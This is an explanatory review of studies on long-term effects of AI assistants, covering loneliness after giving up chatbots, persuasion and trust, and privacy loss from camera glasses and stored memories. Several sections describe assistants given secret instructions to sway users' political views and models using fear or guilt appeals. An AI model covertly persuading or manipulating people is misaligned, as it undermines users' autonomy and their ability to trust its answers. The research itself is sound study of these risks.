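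The experiment randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants, including ChatGPT. It also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, so it could detect use of the phone app.

The control group gave up AI for a day so that its experience would resemble the treatment group's at the start. People in both groups agreed to stop, installed the blocker and lost access, which made it harder for them to guess what the researchers expected. If the control group had kept using AI throughout, its members might have realised that they were the comparison and answered accordingly. Zhao and colleagues also hoped that the short break would keep dropout rates similar in the two groups. The break had only a small drawback, because one day without AI should have little effect on two weeks of ordinary use.

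The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |

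The benefit was small. With an effect of −0.10, the average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54% of the control group. In daily surveys, the two-week group also reported meeting more people, and this difference grew during the break. Time spent socialising also rose steadily relative to the control group, but it was not significantly higher overall. Working hours did not change significantly.

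People who gave up AI apparently felt a little less lonely, but giving it up had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing.

Participants' explanations support the idea that AI had been replacing some human contact, though only for a minority. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement and a similar share described little or no change. In 8% of answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would normally have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues.

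The estimated reduction in loneliness is larger two weeks after the break than during it, but this is weak evidence that the benefit grew. The *p*-values imply a plausible range of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 during the break and −0.30 to −0.03 afterwards, so the true effects could easily be the same. It is also unclear whether people had returned to their old habits by then. The two-week group said they were still using AI less than the control group, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference.

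### Years of use and minutes per day

Stopping reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, and each step up in account age strengthened the effect by 0.11. If a step is one standard deviation, as is usual in such models, the break reduced loneliness by about 0.21 for people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and did almost nothing for those whose accounts were one standard deviation newer. The time people said they spent with AI each day made no difference (0.002).

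This finding bears most directly on the case for long studies. If years of use change whom people turn to for help, a trial that gives newcomers a chatbot for a month will miss most of the effect, however many minutes a day they use it. An audit that measures only current daily use would miss it too. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that time spent with the chatbot explains the link between heavy use and worse outcomes in the MIT and OpenAI trial. If daily minutes were causing loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping.

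But the researchers did not assign account age at random. People who joined ChatGPT early may differ from later users in their jobs, their interests or how readily they adapt when they lose a tool. The comparison with daily time is also uneven, because people probably remember when they opened an account more accurately than they estimate their daily minutes. Errors in those estimates would hide a real relationship. The experiment included only people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so it had no very light users for comparison.

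A stronger test would have the same people stop using AI more than once, perhaps after six months of use and again after two years. If the benefit of stopping grew for each person, differences between early and late adopters could not explain the increase.

### Was it the absence of AI?

Volunteers had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the people who depended on it most. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group could earn only $5.71. This may be why the control group lost more people despite its easier task. In the control group, 74% completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 86% of the two-week group. By the final follow-up, 442 of the original 625 participants remained. Zhao and colleagues also analysed the end-of-break results with more weight given to the kinds of people who had left, and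 the estimates were similar.

The larger bonus might have cheered people up, but a general lift in mood should have appeared in their answers about emotional state, and it did not. The influence of people's expectations is harder to rule out. People knew whether they had regained access to AI after a day, and those still without it had to report every day how many people they had met. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to be more sociable, and then described their days that way or made more effort to see friends. The blocker recorded some of their behaviour with AI, but all the evidence about loneliness and social contact was self-reported.

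The effect was also only 0.10, while the researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect a difference of 0.30. The result was barely statistically significant, and such results are more likely to overstate the true effect than to understate it.

A more basic uncertainty is whether people benefited from giving up AI or from any interruption to their routine. Zhao and colleagues note that people who gave up social media in earlier experiments also spent more time with others offline. Among the two-week group's explanations, 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which would fit either kind of break. Asking relatives for help instead of a chatbot is more specific to giving up AI. A third group that gave up something else, such as online video, for the same payment would help separate the two explanations.

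Withdrawal itself can be disruptive. In a smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea kept diaries during four working days without AI. They were frustrated, lowered their standards for writing and put some tasks off until the study ended. Several felt they were burdening people by asking for help, although two found the human help better than the AI's. During a short break, participants can postpone work that they would eventually have to do, so their extra time with other people might not last if the break became permanent.

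*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the opposite experiment. A randomly chosen half of the French participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and led them to eat more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365. A trial that large can reliably detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so its results do not conflict with the null result of Guingrich and Graziano's much smaller trial.

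Loneliness therefore rose when people added AI and fell when they removed it, so the Stanford result is less likely to have come only from a refreshing change of routine. However, the French group had a daily task that the control group did not, which was to talk about personal matters. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. That would not explain why people who mostly used ChatGPT for work felt less lonely without it.

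## Persuasion and trust over weeks: an eight-week hidden-persuasion experiment

Researchers who followed users for weeks found small effects on loneliness and attachment that shorter tests would have missed. In persuasion research so far, by contrast, chatbots have changed many people's minds in a single conversation, but when researchers hid a persuasive goal in an everyday assistant for eight weeks, users' opinions barely changed.

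### What single conversations show

Google DeepMind ran one of the largest tests of manipulation and published some of the results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model it tested. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then discussed the subject with the model or read a set of one-sided cards, and answered again.

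The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the other version only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both changed more opinions than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two versions.

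Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to adopt the model's view if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. In the finance and health experiments, the version told to manipulate did better on one measure of belief, but the researchers did not count its tactics there. Still, the policy results support Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues' warning that finding manipulative language does not show whether it swayed anyone.

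*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers four experiments with 6,923 people. In one of them, AI models and elite debaters argued for positions on British policy. The AI models shifted agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, who had prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them.

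Most of the effect was temporary. When the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. But an assistant that people use every day could repeat its arguments before the effect wore off.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

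For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant to test this possibility. It resembled a commercial chatbot, with web search, file uploads and hands-free voice, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the assistant through paid tasks such as planning a trip.

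In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people):** the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instructions.
- **Open persuasion (632 people):** the assistant had no such instructions either, but in the final survey these people had one conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view.

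Under its secret instructions, the assistant was to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. For example, after answering a question about whether automation threatened bookkeeping jobs, it might add that a basic income would protect people between jobs. Velez and colleagues chose this policy because few Americans have firm opinions about it and everyday conversations offer many chances to mention it. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

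Participants gave informed consent, and the researchers warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. Review boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt. The published ethics statement does not mention a debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what they did and why. Google DeepMind's participants were debriefed with a video and a compulsory quiz. Debriefing is especially important after hidden persuasion, because people may otherwise keep an opinion without knowing where it came from.

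### A tenth of the effect

The researchers measured opinions with three questions on five-point scales. They asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, and whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on. They combined the answers into an index and counted movement towards the assistant's side as positive. About 81% of each group answered the final survey.

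The table gives the estimated effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Index, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of hidden persuasion was barely statistically significant, in a test for movement in the intended direction only. The researchers also asked one of the three questions in seven weekly surveys. They found no significant effect in any week and no clear sign that influence built up over time.

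The comparison favors the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it when they found the hidden effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

### Weak persuasion, or too little of it?

People in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in 3.4% of them. In about half of those, the assistant mentioned the policy without clearly arguing its assigned side. It argued that side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person, and only 44% of the group had even one such conversation.

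These figures would have been lower if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested questions about the economy to every participant's home screen, whichever group they were in. By the end, 60% had seen a mention.

The estimate of 0.034 comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers compare everyone assigned to a treatment with everyone not assigned to it, whether or not they received it. In a drug trial, for example, the treatment group would include patients who never took their pills.

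Counting only the 44% who encountered the argument would undo the benefit of random assignment, because people who ask an assistant about wages and rent may differ in income or politics from people who ask it for recipes. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem, but it combines the strength of a treatment with the share of people who received it. The small effect could mean that hidden persuasion is weak, or that it is strong but rarely reaches anyone.

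Researchers can separate these explanations by dividing the effect by the increase in the share of people reached. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to hidden persuasion raised that share by 51 percentage points:

effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

The confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.14, well below the 0.36 for an open conversation. The calculation assumes that the secret instructions affected opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If vaguer mentions also persuaded people, the effect of the arguments would be even smaller.

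The hidden arguments had a small overall effect partly because they reached only 51% of people, but they must also have been much less persuasive than the open conversation. If they had been equally persuasive, the overall effect would have been about 0.18 even with that limited reach. The actual effect was about a fifth of that.

The hidden persuasion was very brief. When the assistant raised basic income, the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. At that rate, the average person read roughly 120 words about basic income in eight weeks. The experiment is good evidence that passing remarks have little effect, but it did not test a hidden goal in long conversations about the policy itself.

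### Other explanations for the small effect

The assistant's models could persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 participants, Velez and colleagues found that a single conversation with DeepSeek about basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, and one with Claude shifted them by 0.82.

Secrecy alone does not explain the result either. In an earlier pilot, the researchers paid the same participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It followed secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media benefits mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account. The secret instructions shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the shift in the main experiment. A hidden goal can evidently have more influence when people discuss the subject directly.

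The researchers also replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening for persuasion. The third of people with the most predicted openings were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, although they later had more persuasive conversations on average (1.87 compared with 0.78).

This check may have missed a larger effect from more conversations. If 1.2 conversations produced an effect of 0.034, each contributed about 0.03. The extra 1.09 conversations should then have added only about 0.03, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

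Some influence may also have faded before the final survey. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before they answered, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. Velez and colleagues warn against treating these figures as causal, because people chose when to talk about the economy. Few openings, brief remarks and some fading between them most plausibly explain the small overall effect.

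Other political subjects would probably offer even fewer chances to persuade users. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company could make its assistant raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. It could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, but the experiment did not test this.

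Before release, an auditor can measure how persuasive a model is in conversation, but not how often users will give it a chance to persuade them. In this experiment, following users lowered the estimated risk. Auditors could still help catch hidden persuasion, because it has to appear in what an assistant writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders compare a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time.

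### Suspicion without a loss of trust

Average trust in the assistant rose slightly in weekly surveys before the hidden persuasion began, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, a larger increase than for AI in general. Participants may have come to trust the assistant more as they got used to it, but each average included only the people who answered that week, so some of the rise could come from dissatisfied people dropping out.

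The published weekly trust ratings end before the persuasion begins. At the end of the eight weeks, trust was almost the same with and without hidden persuasion (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, −0.04 to 0.09). The number of messages people had sent was also about the same.

People showed some suspicion when asked more specific questions, though not when asked about general trust. Those in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than those in the no-persuasion group to say that the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or seemed to be trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 for each).

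### Whether trust grows with use

Experiments with repeated conversations suggest that trust in an assistant depends partly on whether people find out when it is wrong. Single-session tests would underestimate an assistant's influence if trust simply grew with use.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five science and logic questions, one after another, with an AI adviser. Some advisers had always been right in the earlier conversations and others always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from the accurate adviser 67% of the time and from the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and a good record gave an adviser no reliable advantage. People tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start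 and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

That is worrying because people often ask AI about things they cannot check. Someone who takes poor advice about a pension may not discover the mistake for twenty years. But the conversations lasted five minutes at most, so the experiments do not show how trust changes over months.

In *Tailored to you*, another Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 992 participants to an ordinary model, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a summary of their answers to a personal questionnaire. Participants discussed relationships with their assigned model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation. However, everyone had the same number of conversations, so the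 trial tested the effect of repetition less rigorously than that of personalisation.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each talked to one of four models once a week for four weeks. Each participant discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and kept the same topic throughout. Participants answered questions about their trust in language models before each session, and afterwards rated how much their opinion had changed. The researchers checked that the trust questions measured the same thing in every session, so scores can be compared over time. They published the dataset as a resource and did not estimate how trust or opinions changed.

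Attrition was heavy among the 2,644 people who registered, and any analysis of the data will have to allow for it. The conversations were also unlike ordinary use. The platform encouraged people to challenge the model, and the model had instructions to point out fallacies and never let people change the subject.

### Agreement without a lasting skill

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) studied a beneficial kind of persuasion. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed each item with an AI that tried to talk them out of mistakes, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items by themselves.

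The AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. Over the month, a measure of how often people agreed with it, based on phrases such as "that makes sense" in the conversations, also rose from 20.9% to 28.5%.

This increase doesn't necessarily mean that people had become less critical. The researchers had already removed the news items that the AI misjudged, so agreeing with it was usually sensible. They did not test whether people would notice if the AI started making mistakes.

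Participants showed no sign of learning to spot fake news on their own. Before using the AI in the last session, they were 6.8 points less accurate than before using it in the first, though this difference was not significant. Immediately after using the AI in the last session, their accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower than at the same stage of the first. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation, but tiredness could also explain a drop that appeared mainly at the end of a session. No control group did the same tasks without AI.

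### How long changed opinions last

A small experiment in Hong Kong seems to contradict the evidence that persuasion fades. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants discussed four of these scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgement, and four with a neutral chatbot. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the scenarios again.

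The table compares the size of the change soon after persuasion with what remained later.

| Experiment | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 12.9 percentage points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after nine (not significant) |
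| Teng and colleagues, towards leniency | 0.50 points on a nine-point scale | 0.67 points after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, towards strictness | 1.25 points on a nine-point scale | 1.48 points after two weeks |

Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger, but the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those right after the conversations. An effect that lasts two weeks could also still fade later. In the social media pilot, more than half of the effect remained after three weeks, but little or none after nine.

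The design may also have exaggerated the change. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even without persuasion, which would look like persuasion by the chatbot. The neutral scenarios had average ratings near the middle, so they are a weak check on this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but the result needs repeating with more people and the direction of persuasion chosen at random.

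Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. That inference is uncertain, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

### Voices and avatars

No published study appears to have followed people through weeks of persuasion by an AI voice or avatar. Velez and colleagues' assistant could speak, but their estimates combine people who used its voice with those who only typed. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants spoke and the chatbot replied in text, so that its tone of voice could not affect the results.

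There is evidence that spoken AI can persuade people in the short term. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people had a four-turn spoken conversation with an AI and changed their views more than people in control conversations. They could also read a transcript, so voice was not the only channel. In a larger experiment, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations changed opinions, especially when the AI argued that something did not go far enough. Neither study shows whether a familiar voice becomes more persuasive over time, or whether people get used to it as they did to the warm assistants in the UK trial.

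Even less is known about the effects of giving an assistant a face and body. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that animates an avatar using the audio from a commercial voice assistant. Researchers could use it to give some participants an assistant with a body and others the same assistant with only a voice, then compare how trust and opinions change in the two groups.

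## Privacy loss: camera glasses and information that adds up

The studies described so far measured changes in people who chose to use an AI system or agreed to join a trial. Camera glasses also affect bystanders, who have done neither. The glasses look like ordinary eyewear but contain a camera, microphones, speakers and a link to an AI assistant, so a wearer can look at a building and ask what it is. The best-known model, from Ray-Ban and Meta, has sold more than two million units. Bystanders may have their faces and voices sent to Meta without knowing it.

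Privacy loss is also harder to measure than loneliness, which people can report in a questionnaire. People often do not know who has recorded them or what a company has kept, so researchers have to find out both what data a system holds and what the person understood or allowed.

### The recording light

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a small white light that is meant to warn bystanders when the wearer takes a photo or video. Hamburg's data protection commissioner tested it in a technical and legal investigation (PPC Land, 2026). The investigators found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to people standing close and looking straight at the frame. On second-generation glasses, the light stayed off when the wearer asked the assistant about the surroundings.

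Meta says the camera switches off if someone covers the light. The investigators got around this with certain stickers and paints, which hid the light but let through enough daylight that the sensor didn't detect a cover. The glasses also checked for a cover only at the start of a video, so a wearer could begin filming and then hide the light.

An auditor could have found these faults before release by testing one pair of glasses in sunlight. A slightly larger test, with members of the public, would also have shown that many people do not know what the light means. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train AI*, cites a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal. About 65% could not confidently tell the glasses from ordinary ones.

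In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked people in China whether such a light was enough. They surveyed 293 people as bystanders and 232 as wearers, although fewer than a quarter of the wearers had ever used camera glasses and the rest were potential users.

| | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| The light is sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| It is too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
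| It is invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| It means nothing to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| The wearer can deliberately cover it | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| A sound should also signal recording | 71.7% | 58.6% |

Wearers and bystanders did not differ significantly in how adequate they found the light. The level of support is uncertain, because elsewhere in the survey only 6.1% of bystanders and 18.5% of wearers thought the light sufficient by itself. Wang and colleagues had also shown all participants annotated photographs of the light and explained what it meant, whereas most people who meet a wearer in the street have had no such explanation.

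### Two weeks with the glasses

Wearers also doubt that the light works. *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024) studied 15 people who kept diaries for two weeks about wearing Ray-Ban Stories, the predecessor of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and were then interviewed. Six already used the glasses and nine were new to them. The diaries and interviews covered how people recorded, what might alert others to the camera, who was responsible for bystanders' privacy, and how wearers tried to protect it.

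Participants thought that glare, distance and crowds could hide the recording light, and that people unfamiliar with the glasses would not understand it. Without a reliable signal, they felt responsible for explaining the glasses and protecting bystanders' privacy themselves. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this responsibility as an emotional burden that affected how participants used the glasses. Participants also felt that wearing the glasses carried a stigma. They wanted a conspicuous light so that others would know about the recording, but also a discreet one so that nobody would stare.

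New users thought more critically about the glasses than existing users did. This may be because wearers stop worrying about bystanders as recording becomes routine. But the most worried buyers may instead have returned their glasses within a month, leaving less worried people among the existing users. The researchers also recruited through an online forum for Ray-Ban Stories, which probably attracts enthusiasts.

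Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger survey. Wearers who were more familiar with camera glasses were less concerned about bystanders' privacy, while bystanders' concern was high at every level of familiarity. This survey also compared different people at one moment. To learn whether owners become less careful, researchers would have to follow the same new owners for perhaps a year, including those who stop using the glasses.

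### What bystanders experience

The diaries describe bystanders only from the wearers' point of view. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure how often bystanders noticed the recording, as Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, a survey of the field. Of the 14 works on privacy and consent that the survey summarises, only the diary study followed people through weeks of use, and none followed bystanders.

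The best evidence from bystanders concerns imagined situations. Wang and colleagues described six settings, including a street, a hospital and a gym. On a seven-point scale, wearers on average rated recording as more reasonable than not in every setting, from 5.92 on a street with travel companions to 4.17 in a gym among strangers. Bystanders' concern was highest in the gym, at 5.46. Depending on the setting, 52–80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera and 26–51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. These are people's predictions of their own behavior, and they apply only if the person notices the camera.

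People are also more willing to wear smart glasses than to be recorded by them. Bitkom, a German industry association, reports in its press release *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026) that 43% of people would wear smart glasses, but 76% do not want others to record them with a pair, and 62% would not let a wearer into their home.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that people who feel uneasy about possible recording may change their behaviour, become less spontaneous and conform more. This could happen even if nobody is filming. The effect might also grow as the glasses become common, which makes it a good subject for a long-term study.

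But researchers who recruited only owners of the glasses would miss this effect. They would do better to follow the people who use a place, such as a gym or a swimming pool. The Dutch data protection authority has urged venue owners to ban camera glasses through their house rules, so researchers could compare venues before and after a ban. Venues that ban the glasses may differ from those that don't, perhaps because they have already had complaints, so researchers would need to measure how freely people behaved in both kinds of venue before any ban.

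A person's use of AI can involve bystanders even without a camera. *Futuring Social Assemblages*, a three-phase design study with 24 participants from the Georgia Institute of Technology, found privacy harms for "secondary users", people whom an AI user involves inadvertently. For example, a woman might paste a friend's messages about his divorce into a chatbot and ask how to reply. Her choice to use the chatbot shares his private details. The study attributes these harms to a habit of putting the user's immediate experience ahead of relationships with others when designing AI. Design studies like this are good at uncovering problems but cannot show how common they are.

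One remedy is to hide bystanders' faces by default and restore them with consent. *See Me If You Can* (2026) tested reactions to such a system in interviews with nine wearers and nine bystanders. The default could reassure bystanders but frustrate wearers, and people's willingness to be shown depended on who was asking and why. Such systems can also be slow. Gao and colleagues summarise tests of a related system on a small computer, in which the full process took almost 23 seconds for a ten-second clip.

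### Who else sees the recordings

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from Meta's glasses. The workers, employed by a contractor called Sama, labelled the images to teach Meta's AI to interpret them. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one of them said (Fortune, 2026). Other footage showed people having sex, using the toilet and handling bank details.

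*The cost of the smarts behind smart glasses* (A Learning Day, 2026) quotes a worker who described a video in which a man put his glasses on the bedside table and left the room, and his wife then came in and changed her clothes. Even if the husband had agreed to share his data, his wife had not, and he may not have known that the glasses were recording.

Press accounts differ on how much choice wearers had, but bystanders had none under either account. Fortune reports that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Decoder emphasises that the assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video, that users cannot turn this processing off, and that Meta may share the data with third parties.

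Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations. In the United States, lawyers brought a class action over Meta's privacy promises and later amended it to include bystanders, as Fortune reported in September.

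Companies can also find new uses for recordings after people have made them. Since 2025, Meta has trained its AI on European users' interactions unless they object, and in December of that year it began using conversations with its assistant to personalise advertising. The Hamburg investigators concluded that training on bystanders' faces and voices generally has no legal basis in the EU. Bystanders can object, but their objection does not cover data Meta has already used.

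Few bystanders will get that far. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that someone has filmed you. In October 2026, EU governments backed a change that would leave people without an unconditional right to object to AI training. In November, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of the glasses and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by 24 December.

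An audit at release could examine the glasses' light and terms of service, but not later uses or functions added by updates. The Hamburg investigators found empty tables for grouping faces in the companion app's database, but detected no active facial recognition. In June 2026, however, the magazine *WIRED* and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the software could be made to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Meta changed the software later that month.

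Facial recognition would greatly increase what the recordings reveal. A clip of a stranger on a bus usually reveals little, but if software can recognise the same face outside a clinic on Tuesday and at a political meeting on Thursday, the three clips together form a partial record of that person's life.

### Four harmless conversations

Information about a user can add up in the same way. Li and colleagues note that details shared for separate tasks can reveal more when someone combines them. Suppose a woman in a town of 80,000 adults uses an assistant that remembers earlier sessions, and over several months she has the four conversations below. The figures are invented.

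| Session | Likely result of testing that session alone | Adults in town who fit this detail | Adults expected to fit all details so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| She shows it a damaged parcel, with a street sign in view | Pass: helpful advice on a refund | 160 | 160 |
| She asks how to reach a named school by 8.50 | Pass: accurate directions | 400 | 16 |
| She asks whether her epilepsy medicine causes drowsiness | Pass: accurate, suitably cautious answer | 800 | 0.16 |
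| She asks for a meal plan for four night shifts followed by four nights off | Pass: sensible meal plan | 1,600 | 0.003 |

The last column starts with the 160 adults who live on the street. The school is nearby, so suppose that one in ten of them takes a child there, compared with one in 200 adults across the town. That leaves 16. If one adult in 100 takes the medicine and one in 50 works those shifts, the expected number falls to

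160 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.0032.

Because the expected number is so far below one, the woman is almost certainly the only person who fits all four details. The calculation assumes that the medicine and the shifts are unrelated to each other, to the street and to the school. If the street were next to a hospital, more of its residents would work nights and the expected number would be higher, but probably still well below one.

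She has never given her name, but someone who combined the four conversations could find her by waiting on the street on a school morning, and would know which nights she is away from home. Her employer might also want to know that she has epilepsy, because she works nights and lack of sleep can trigger seizures. No single conversation contains all of these details.

An assistant can also add to the profile on its own. Li and colleagues point out that it can ask questions that draw out more information, and that language models can infer private attributes from ordinary text. These inferences may be wrong, and an assistant with memory can keep repeating the mistake. If the woman had asked about the medicine for her mother, the assistant might still assume a year later that the woman herself has epilepsy.

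A tester could check for much of this before release by loading the four conversations into the assistant's memory and asking when the house is likely to be empty, as someone who had picked up the woman's unlocked phone might. This would measure what the system will combine and reveal, but not how many real users have disclosed a similar set of facts or whether they remember doing so. Someone who showed the assistant a parcel in March may not think of it when she mentions her shifts in October.

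People may also believe they have erased information that still exists. The Hamburg investigators found that deleting conversations with Meta's assistant left the same queries in a separate voice log, in a different menu. Withdrawing consent to voice storage stopped new recordings from being saved but did not delete the old ones. A study could ask people what they think the assistant still holds and compare their answers with the actual records. This would measure privacy loss more directly than asking whether they feel their data is safe.

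### Does disclosure grow with use?

Limited evidence from studies that followed chatbot users suggests that some disclose more over time. In the UK relationship trial, the gap in self-disclosure between people who discussed emotional subjects and people who discussed politics grew from 4 points to 9 over the month. The emotional group may have become more open, but the gap could also have grown because the politics group disclosed less, so this figure alone does not show that anyone disclosed more than at the start.

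The year-long survey of Character.AI users also linked heavier early use to more disclosure later, but the heaviest users may have been people who would have confided in any chatbot.

Users may also disclose less over time, just as the warm assistants became less appealing in the UK trial. They might run out of relevant facts, grow bored or become more careful. But the total matters more for privacy than the weekly amount. Suppose someone reveals ten new personal facts in the first week and 10% fewer each week after that. By the end of a year they are revealing almost nothing new, but an assistant that stores everything has about 100 facts. A researcher who measured only the final week's disclosures would conclude that the risk had nearly disappeared, even though the profile was at its largest.

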